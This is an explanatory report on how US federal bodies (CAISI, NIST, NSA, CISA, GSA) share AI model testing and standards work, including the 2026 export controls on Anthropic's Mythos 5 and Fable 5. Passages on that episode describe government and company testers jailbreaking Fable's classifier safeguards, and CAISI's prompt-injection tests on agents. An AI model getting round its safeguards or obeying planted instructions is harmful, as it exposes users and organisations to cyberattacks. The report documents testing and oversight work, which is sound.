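# Overlapping AI Testing and Standards Bodies in the US Federal Government

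## What federal AI testing is, and what counts as duplication

Several federal bodies share the work of testing artificial intelligence in the United States. CAISI, a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, deals most directly with AI companies. CAISI stands for Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the centre's name until autumn 2026. Other parts of NIST also test AI, as does the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and code-security agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, are also involved in testing, guidance, or deciding whose tests count.

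Specialists usually call a test of an AI model an evaluation. It starts with a question, such as whether the model could help someone break into a company's network. The testers collect relevant tasks, connect the model to the software tools it needs, run it many times and score the results. The score alone can be misleading. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that a model's performance depends heavily on its "scaffolding", the tools and instructions around it, so testers have to experiment to find the set-up that brings out its full ability. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because the model may have reached an answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty.

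### Five kinds of work

People use the word "testing" for at least five jobs, and much of the argument about duplication comes from running them together.

Measurement research studies how to test models and produces methods rather than grades for particular models. A recent example, from NIST's news list for CAISI, is AI 800-3, which argues that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators adopt an explicit model for analysing the results. Suppose an AI model solves 120 of 200 hacking tasks. Its 60 per cent score is an exact count for those tasks, but as an estimate of how it would do on all tasks of that kind, the score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, even if the 200 are a random sample. Two models that score a few points apart may therefore not differ in ability. If evaluators don't state which claim a score supports, readers have to guess.

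Standards writing turns methods into agreed documents that others can follow. CAISI is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about how to evaluate "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI model's help. NIST describes both its own guidelines and the international standards it supports as voluntary on its *Super intelligence* page. A company can ignore them unless a law, a rule or a contract makes them binding.

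The third job, the one most people have in mind, is testing particular models before or after release. It centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models currently available. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate their models both before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed earlier agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. CAISI usually gets access to foreign models in a different way. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make the model work. CAISI doesn't need the developer's permission to test such a model.

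Testing a product that an agency may buy is a different exercise, even when the product contains a frontier model. The buyer wants to know whether the tool does the job safely with the office's own data and under its rules. CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the GSA to support evaluation at the purchasing stage for USAi, the GSA's platform for bringing AI tools to federal agencies.

Accreditation means checking the competence and independence of the laboratories or auditors that do the testing. An accreditor does not need to run a model itself. For frontier AI, accreditation is still mostly a plan. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license private "independent verification organizations" to audit AI developers. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy news publication Transformer,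 a frontier company would need a licensed auditor but would not have to act on the auditor's recommendations.

CAISI already does the first four of these jobs, at least in part, on a budget of about $15 million a year. A chart with one box per agency is therefore a poor guide to which agencies duplicate each other's work. Two offices may both be listed under "AI evaluation" even though one writes a guideline and the other tries to break a model's safeguards.

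### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

Since 2010, the law has required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on those with duplicative goals or activities. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for analysts and policymakers, defines the terms it uses.

GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* defines fragmentation as several federal agencies, or several units of one agency, working on the same broad national need when there is room to serve the public better. The science of measuring AI may be an example. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in a public archive of AI policy as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), assigns that subject to NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and other federal science agencies. The field meets the definition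 only if the government could serve people better by arranging the work differently. The guide's online summary omits this condition from its one-line definition, so anyone who relies on the summary can call almost any shared field fragmented.

Overlap, which is closer to duplication, occurs when agencies or programmes have similar goals, use similar activities to reach them, or aim at similar beneficiaries. Two NIST programmes illustrate this. In July 2026 NIST unveiled a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform provides exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. CAISI, also part of NIST, grades models too, though its national security evaluations concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. IFP had already written that much of CAISI's remit "now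 overlaps" with the AI work of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and concluded that NIST could move some of its existing money to CAISI.

Duplication is the narrow case in which two or more agencies carry out the same activities or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries. CAISI and a second agency would be duplicating work if they ran the same hacking tasks on the same version of a model, with the same tools, and sent their scores to the same White House officials. If the second agency drew its tasks from classified intelligence, or tested the model for a department that was thinking of buying it, the two efforts would merely overlap.

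Of the three terms, only duplication means repeated work. GAO places them on a continuum because fragmentation and overlap can be early signs of duplication, though they do not prove it. GAO warns that its definitions do not indicate what caused an arrangement or whether its results are good or bad, and it accepts that several agencies may properly work in one area when the task is complex or very large. Analysts following its guide first identify the overlap, then look separately for both helpful and harmful effects.

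It is harder to tell whether two offices are doing "the same activity" when they test AI models than when they post the same cheque to the same household. Two teams can use the same published set of tasks and still measure different things, since one may have given the model better tools or more attempts, so matching labels on their reports are weak evidence of duplication. For doubtful cases, GAO advises going beyond budget documents and mission statements by reading the agencies' files and interviewing the people who run the programmes and the people who use them. Part of the federal work on AI is classified, so most outside analysts cannot take that step.

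Counting agencies is no more reliable. GAO gives an example from science and mathematics education. Its 2012 review found 209 federal programmes at 13 agencies, while the administration's committee found 252 at 11 in 2013. Much of the difference came from how each defined a programme. The committee, for example, counted only activities with a dedicated budget of at least $300,000 and staff to manage it. A claim about how many federal bodies "test AI" has the same weakness unless the person making it explains which of the five jobs it covers.

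### CAISI's origin and its three names

CAISI has had three names in three years. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after Executive Order 14110 of October 30, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The institute's early work included testing a model before its release, jointly with its British counterpart, and the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, in San Francisco.

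President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, but the institute remained. On June 3 of that year, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presents the change as a break with the past. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said, after complaining of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, administration officials said that dropping "safety" from the name reflected a turn towards innovation and standard-setting.

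The duties in the statement changed less than the language did. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could endanger national security. It would also compare American and foreign systems, look for hidden backdoors in the foreign systems, help industry write voluntary standards, and represent the United States abroad. The limit to unclassified evaluations later became important because Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a separate, classified process for testing models' hacking abilities.

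Seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the AI Action Plan added detail. Its tasks for CAISI cover several of the five kinds of work:

- On model testing, CAISI is to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, among them cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It is also to examine Chinese models for censorship and for Communist Party talking points, and to assess the dangers of adversaries' AI in American infrastructure.
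- On research, it is to help the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, with a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems and making them harder to attack. It is also to join a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses.
- On guidance, it is to help NIST publish guidelines so that agencies can evaluate AI for their own purposes, and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.
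- On foreign projects, it is to work with the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and White House offices to gather and share intelligence about frontier AI abroad.

Few of these tasks belong to CAISI alone. The hackathon, for example, involves the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Science Foundation and universities. Much of what a GAO analyst might now call fragmentation was therefore deliberate. The plan also only recommends actions to agencies and, as IFP points out, does not bind them.

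On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the order did not change the legal definition, so SI is whatever US law already defines as AI. Old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as a result of the order. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that more than two months later some agencies were still writing "AI".

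The centre's work has hardly changed under its new name. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six duties as Lutnick's statement of June 2025, nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". One small difference relevant to overlap is that the current list refers only to NIST organisations and NIST staff, whereas the 2025 list twice names the Information Technology Laboratory as CAISI's partner on standards.

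### What CAISI lacks

No act of Congress establishes CAISI. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists it among the federal centres of technical expertise that no statute authorises, and Transformer reports that its responsibilities are not in law. A bill before the House Science Committee (2026) would establish the centre within NIST and give it a fourth name.

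Without a statute, the centre is exposed to the decisions of whoever holds the White House. In April 2026, according to Transformer, the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The halt was either brief or partial, since NIST's news list now includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. In November the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A statute would give Congress a text to hold the administration to, though it would not rule out any of this.

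CAISI also cannot require developers to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a problem. Its access to unreleased American models depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. Other officials have stronger powers. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, made the formal decision. The agency had apparently tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer's reporting suggests that CAISI's findings had little effect on the outcome.

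Legal power may matter less than this suggests. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot compel developers either, yet Transformer judges it more influential than CAISI, partly because its staff have close ties to the prime minister's office and the national cyber agency. Transformer also cites the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, in which OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. However, CAISI may have reported findings that the companies did not publish.

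## Which agencies test frontier models for security risks

A company can submit an unreleased frontier model to the federal government for testing in two ways, but no federal law requires it to use either. The first is through CAISI, whose agreements with developers began in August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. The second, created by Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, covers only hacking ability, and the NSA has the final say.

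### What a developer gives CAISI

A company that goes to CAISI gives the centre's testers its model before release. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards weakened or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Testers need these versions to measure a model's abilities because refusals hide what it can do.

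Test results can differ greatly with and without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, gives an example. The two are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards. Anthropic tested the model on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Without the safeguards, the model ran code of its own choosing in more than half of the cases. When turned on, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Testing only Fable would therefore have shown a lot about the safeguards but little about what the underlying model could do.

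CAISI also attacks safeguards to see whether they hold, which a developer's terms of service would ordinarily forbid. Developers waive those terms and grant CAISI "privileged access" before and after release, according to slides NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in March. NIST doesn't specify whether developers send CAISI a copy of the model or let CAISI staff access it on the developers' own computers.

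CAISI runs the tests, but evaluators from other agencies may take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This makes the limits of CAISI's role less clear, because in 2025 Lutnick gave it the lead on unclassified evaluations only.

The developer receives the results in confidence so that it can repair its safeguards, and CAISI uses them to improve its own methods. CAISI also aims to pass findings to other national security agencies. The public sees much less of the results. By May 2026 the centre had finished more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without giving a reason, according to Transformer. The halt to CAISI's publications followed in June.

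With the May agreements, five American developers have publicly announced arrangements with CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises the original two agreements because they neither made the testing public nor covered every frontier company. The newer agreements partly fix the gap in coverage, but little has changed on openness.

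### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI borrows expertise through a taskforce that it chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The Safety Institute set it up in November 2024. The founding members, as listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's chief digital and AI office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
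- Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH)

By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. Their subjects include nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

As designed, TRAINS is the government's best protection against repeated testing. One office deals with the developer and obtains the model, and the others lend people and equipment instead of each negotiating for access. It is less clear how well this works. In 2024 NIST promised new test methods, joint risk assessments and exercises in which teams attack a model, but its page on the taskforce lists no finished ones. Sixteen months after the launch, the first goal on CAISI's slides was still to "operationalize" the collaboration. More encouragingly, NIST reported in the May announcement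 that evaluators from across government "regularly provide feedback" through the taskforce. But feedback is a looser arrangement than joint testing, and an agency can give it while also running its own test.

### The classified process under EO 14409

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, sets out a different series of steps if the company's new model is unusually good at breaking into computers.

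The first is a classified benchmark, a set of tests with a threshold. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) build it together. They must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through NIST's director). The order doesn't mention CAISI.

The NSA's director then decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and is a "covered frontier model", in consultation with the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. Neither NIST nor the Treasury is on that list. NIST, which has the longest record of agreements with AI developers, may comment on how the benchmark works but has no guaranteed say in whether a particular model is covered.

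A participating developer can ask for a decision on whether its model qualifies while the model is still in development. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. The 30 days count back from the partners' access, not the public release, so a company that planned to let banks and utilities try its model on October 1, and everyone else on November 1, could open it to the government from September 1. The company and the government would also choose the partners together.

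The order attaches no penalty to this process and expressly says that section 3 must not be read as a licensing or pre-approval requirement. A developer could skip the process, or release a model after learning that it is over the threshold. Designation is more about sharing a model than stopping it. For example, CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

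The Congressional Research Service says the process could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. It adds that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. It also finds the agencies' roles in building the benchmark unclear, and its own summary illustrates the problem. The summary lists the NSA first among the agencies responsible for the benchmark, the position it uses for the lead agency, but the order names the Treasury first and doesn't call any department the lead.

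The agencies had until August 1 to finish. On August 5, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. The White House finalised the voluntary framework that month but, according to CBS News, had not released it to the public by September 10.

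DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported in late August that the NSA was taking a key role in the new testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell what the tests are, where the threshold lies or who has agreed to take part. They also can't tell whether the NSA reuses CAISI's findings, which matters most for duplication. Before the framework was finished, Transformer wrote that CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing. If so, the framework gives CAISI a role that the order did not.

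### Who tests for which danger

More agencies work on hacking than on any other security risk. CAISI tests models for it, the NSA has its classified benchmark, and CISA belongs to TRAINS and helps design that benchmark. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the offices the company worked with over ten weeks while the government developed the order's approach: the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department including CAISI, and "relevant national security agencies". Lutnick's statement a year earlier had made CAISI industry's main point of contact.

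Some of this work on hacking, such as CAISI's research on attacks against AI agents, is separate from the order's benchmark because it measures how well a model resists hackers rather than how well it hacks. In these attacks, an outsider plants hidden instructions in a document or email and the agent obeys them. To see how often they succeed, CAISI built an imitation of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. It also uses an automated system that keeps refining its attacks to measure how much effort it takes to break different models.

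Under the order, CISA advises on designations and works with the Treasury and the NSA on a clearinghouse meant to find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. None of those tasks requires CISA to test frontier models on its own, so it mainly uses other people's results.

The remaining area is offensive ability. CAISI and the NSA both test whether a model can find and exploit flaws, so their work certainly overlaps. It may not be duplication, because the NSA presumably knows about real attacks that CAISI's unclassified tasks can't include, which would make its tests different in substance. But this is unproven because the benchmark is secret. CAISI's agreements include a clause that allows classified testing, which could lead the two teams to share one set-up or to build two that do the same thing.

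There is less sign of duplicate testing for biological weapons risks. CAISI tests models for these risks and can draw on the NIH and the Energy Department's laboratories through TRAINS. Their roles are designed to be complementary, since CAISI has access to the models and the others have much of the biological expertise, but NIST doesn't publish what each contributes to each test. The NSA's process doesn't overlap with this work because the benchmark covers only hacking.

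The same limit means that evidence of biological risk, however alarming, can't make a model "covered" under EO 14409. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to develop new chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It was particularly worried by an exercise in which six teams used the model to plan a defence for crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams of general microbiologists beat all three teams that included plant disease specialists. If federal biologists thought Anthropic had drawn the wrong conclusion, they couldn't use the order to designate the model.

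For chemical weapons, CAISI again does its own testing and TRAINS again includes the subject, but none of the published documents gives another agency the lead. Anthropic's trial for the same system card compared seven chemists with doctorates who used the model with three who had only the internet, and outside specialists graded their work. Few people can take part in such a trial or grade it, so agencies might prefer to work together. A second agency repeating the trial would compete for the same people, but two agencies that pooled their chemists could run a larger trial than either could alone.

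Nuclear risk is the clearest example of complementary work. The AI Action Plan included nuclear weapons among the dangers CAISI was to evaluate, but the centre's March slides list only cyber, chemical and biological testing as its own. Much of the relevant knowledge is held by the Energy Department, whose laboratories design the country's nuclear warheads. The department brought ten laboratories into TRAINS, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). Testers can judge whether a model has described a weapon correctly only if they know the right answer, which is secret. CAISI can arrange access to the model, but it needs the Energy Department's experts to grade the output.

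The Energy Department's role in classified work may be growing beyond nuclear weapons. Three days after EO 14409, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this work could include joint testing. The memorandum could therefore bring the Energy Department into an area where CAISI and the NSA already overlap, even without the mandatory Energy Department programme that some members of Congress want.

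### The blocking of Mythos and Fable

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order and well before the NSA's process was ready, the government imposed export controls that took two of the most capable American models offline. The episode is the best public evidence of how much weight officials give federal test results when they have to decide quickly.

Anthropic had released both models on June 9, Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using its models in cyber defence. Fable's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Most blocked requests then go to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Because Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, anyone who gets past the classifiers may gain access to some of Mythos's abilities.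 Such a bypass is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak unlocks most kinds of hacking at once.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's abilities and Fable's safeguards. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious operation, though not reliably a complete one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released Fable, and the institute warned that these were interim results from a compressed schedule. Anthropic also had GraySwan run a public contest in which hackers attacked very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. About 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a particular task.

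American testing is harder to trace. The system card's chapter on hacking names the British institute and several private firms, but no US agency. CAISI may still have taken part, since the chapter also describes tests by an "additional external partner" that Anthropic doesn't identify. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, the British institute and others to attack the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Transformer also reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the ban. Federal testers had therefore very likely examined the model, but their findings are not public.

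A warning from Amazon prompted the White House to impose the ban. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed their findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear why Amazon had decided to test Fable and when it first told Anthropic.

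*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Axios reports that Anthropic received the formal letter at 5:21 p.m. and attributes it to the White House, but Rasser and Fortune both name Lutnick, whose department administers export controls.

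The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Because the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides gave different accounts of what went wrong. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. In Sacks's account, Fortune reports, the government imposed the controls reluctantly. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

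Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws. Officials still maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities.

When Anthropic described the Amazon findings on June 12, it mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known. By June 30, it had added that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. It had also repeated the work on other models by then. Three less capable models, including a Chinese one, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. Rasser,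 who warns against presuming that Anthropic's claims are correct, wrote in late July that it was still unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims.

The British results make the decision look stranger. On June 9 Anthropic published findings from British government testers, who had jailbroken Fable well enough to carry out parts of an attack. There is no sign that the US government reacted. Three days later it acted on a report from Amazon whose contents were milder, at least as Anthropic describes them. Officials may have seen something in the Amazon report that Anthropic has played down. Otherwise, how the finding reached them seems to have mattered more than how serious it was.

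The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer calls it the outcome of a "war of influence" among people with access to the president. It names Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders, with Lutnick apparently less important. It also cites Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the discussions when the White House first responded to Mythos: the national cyber director, Bessent, Lutnick, the Commerce official in charge of export controls and three White House aides. None came from CAISI, the NSA or CISA. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

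Earlier disputes may also have mattered. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cites a Washington Post report that the conflict predated Fable's release and that Anthropic's decision to admit 150 more organisations to Glasswing on June 2 helped cause it. If the White House had already prepared the controls, testing Fable's safeguards would have made little difference. But this account rests on one newspaper's reporting, and Sacks's version contradicts it.

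Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the Pentagon dispute, according to a June Nextgov headline linked from *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). Ten days before the ban, Trump had assigned the NSA's director to decide which models have dangerous hacking capabilities.

EO 14409 did not prevent the ban. Its disclaimer of any licensing requirement applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves departments' powers under other laws. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Rasser considers it unsettled whether that law applies when a foreigner merely uses a model that stays on American servers. On June 23, one of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the directive exceeded any legal authority. The controls took effect immediately, and the government did not have to show anyone a test result first.

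Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and users regained access to Fable the next day. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns before the controls were lifted.

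Test results probably mattered more to ending the ban than to starting it. No public account connects the June 12 decision to a federal tester's findings. CAISI's later test of the safeguards at least gave officials a technical reason to change course, but Bessent and Wiles were also pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic and reopen access. The published record doesn't show which mattered more.

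Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
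- how easily other people could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point. It might score high on the last two, because it was little more than a request to fix some code. Two honest assessors could therefore have disagreed about the finding. One might have seen an ability that every rival model had, while the other saw a weakness in the safeguards that anyone could exploit.

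Anthropic also promised to change pre-release testing for models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It said it would give "designated government partners" earlier access to the models and their safeguards, assign its own engineers to work alongside the government's testers, and contribute computing power. It did not say which agencies those partners would be.

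## Which agencies write standards and test AI for government use

An office that buys an AI tool usually wants to know whether it can do the job, which is a simpler question than whether the model could help someone build a weapon. NIST, the GSA and the Defense Department help answer that first question, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the same for medical products. The overlap begins inside NIST, where two groups both test models and write guidance on how to test them.

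### Two testing programmes inside NIST

NIST as a whole has a firmer legal basis for its AI work than CAISI does. Since January 2021, Section 22A of the NIST Act (15 U.S.C. § 278h–1) has required NIST to advance AI standards and guidelines, including standards for detecting bias. It also allows the director to support research on benchmarks, assemble datasets and, since a 2022 amendment, set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail or succumb to attacks. The section authorised funding only through fiscal year 2025, but the main duties have no end date.

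Congress gave these duties to NIST before CAISI or its predecessor existed, so section 22A doesn't specify whether the Information Technology Laboratory or CAISI should run a particular test. It also hasn't prevented the White House from intervening in the laboratory's work. The law required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and to define terms such as fairness and bias. The White House's AI Action Plan has since called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from that framework.

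A slide in NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) compares the roles of the laboratory and CAISI. The laboratory works on measuring how trustworthy AI systems are, helps industry and government make decisions about AI, and promotes American leadership in technical standards. CAISI handles model evaluations, agreements with developers and national security tests. Their work overlaps in measurement science, since CAISI's list also includes "contributing to evaluation metrology".

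NIST was testing AI long before CAISI existed. According to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*, the agency began with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. Its Technology Test and Evaluation Division continued this work in July 2026 by launching the AI Technology Evaluation, in which outside organisations supply an original dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST keeps the data secret because a model trained on the questions could score well from memory.

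NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests:

- In the quantum test (641 trials), the model looks at a measurement from a device that traps single electrons in tiny structures called quantum dots. It estimates how likely it is that the image shows one dot, two dots or none.
- In the genome test (10,000 trials), it sees an image of a small region of a human genome with a description of the variants found there, and decides whether all of them are correct.
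- In the public safety test (3,000 trials), it sees three frames from a video and decides whether they show an emergency.

By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* contained scores for only one system, an unnamed "Example Model 1". Its average error rate on the genome test was 0.56. The measure weights false alarms and misses equally, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The model did slightly worse than that, and with 10,000 trials, chance is an unlikely explanation.

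NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but it will accept only "a very limited number" of new ones in the first phase, according to its road map (NIST, 2026). It also warns in its *FAQs* that nobody should expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks. For now, a genomics laboratory can learn something from the platform about models that read genome images, but very little about AI in general.

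CAISI's evaluations have different subjects, users, data and results:

| | AI Technology Evaluation | CAISI's evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models that developers submit, so far on three image-reading tasks | Frontier models' dangerous abilities and resistance to attack, plus general skill in coding, reasoning and mathematics |
| Main users | Developers and the organisations that supply data | Developers, national security agencies and, for some models, the public |
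| Data | Secret datasets from outside organisations | CAISI's own test environments and private benchmarks from partners |
| Result | A public leaderboard that names each model | Confidential findings for American developers; published assessments of several Chinese models |

The two programmes don't yet duplicate each other. They come closest to doing so with CAISI's automated tests of general ability, which have little to do with security. NIST plans to add language tasks to its new platform. Both groups could then test the same model on similar problems, and a developer might have to prepare that model for two teams at one agency.

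The new platform also fits poorly with what the White House has asked of NIST. Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, writes that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted the agency to concentrate on standards and a common evaluation framework, and to leave sector-specific measures to industry. Quantum devices, genomes and emergency video are all sector-specific. But NIST has a fair reason to build a neutral test with secret data, because companies are unlikely to build one for each other's benefit.

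### Overlapping guidance on how to test

NIST's written guidance overlaps more than its testing does. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft, AI 800-2, on tests that a computer can run and score, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces this draft. In August NIST published a second draft, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a formal standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

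The two drafts are meant for much the same readers. CAISI asked for comments on AI 800-2 from people who evaluate AI and people who use the results, including "business decision-makers" and "procurement specialists". NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the draft of AI 200-2, repeats most of that sentence word for word in its own request for comments. The drafts differ more in content, since a technician could use AI 800-2 to run a benchmark properly, while a manager could use AI 200-2 to decide whether a benchmark would be useful.

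The overlap in definitions is harder to defend, and it is the clearest sign of repeated work in NIST's AI guidance. NIST's 2025 outline proposed definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A year later, NIST asked the public about definitions of the same four terms for AI 200-2. CAISI's draft also has a glossary, and CAISI asked what to add to it. One shared glossary would probably remove most of this repetition.

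AI agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf with little supervision, and NIST has split its work on them by subject. CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 with the Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, CAISI asked the public about agents' security, while the laboratory published a paper on identity and authorisation, which cover how an agent proves whom it works for and what that person has allowed it to do.

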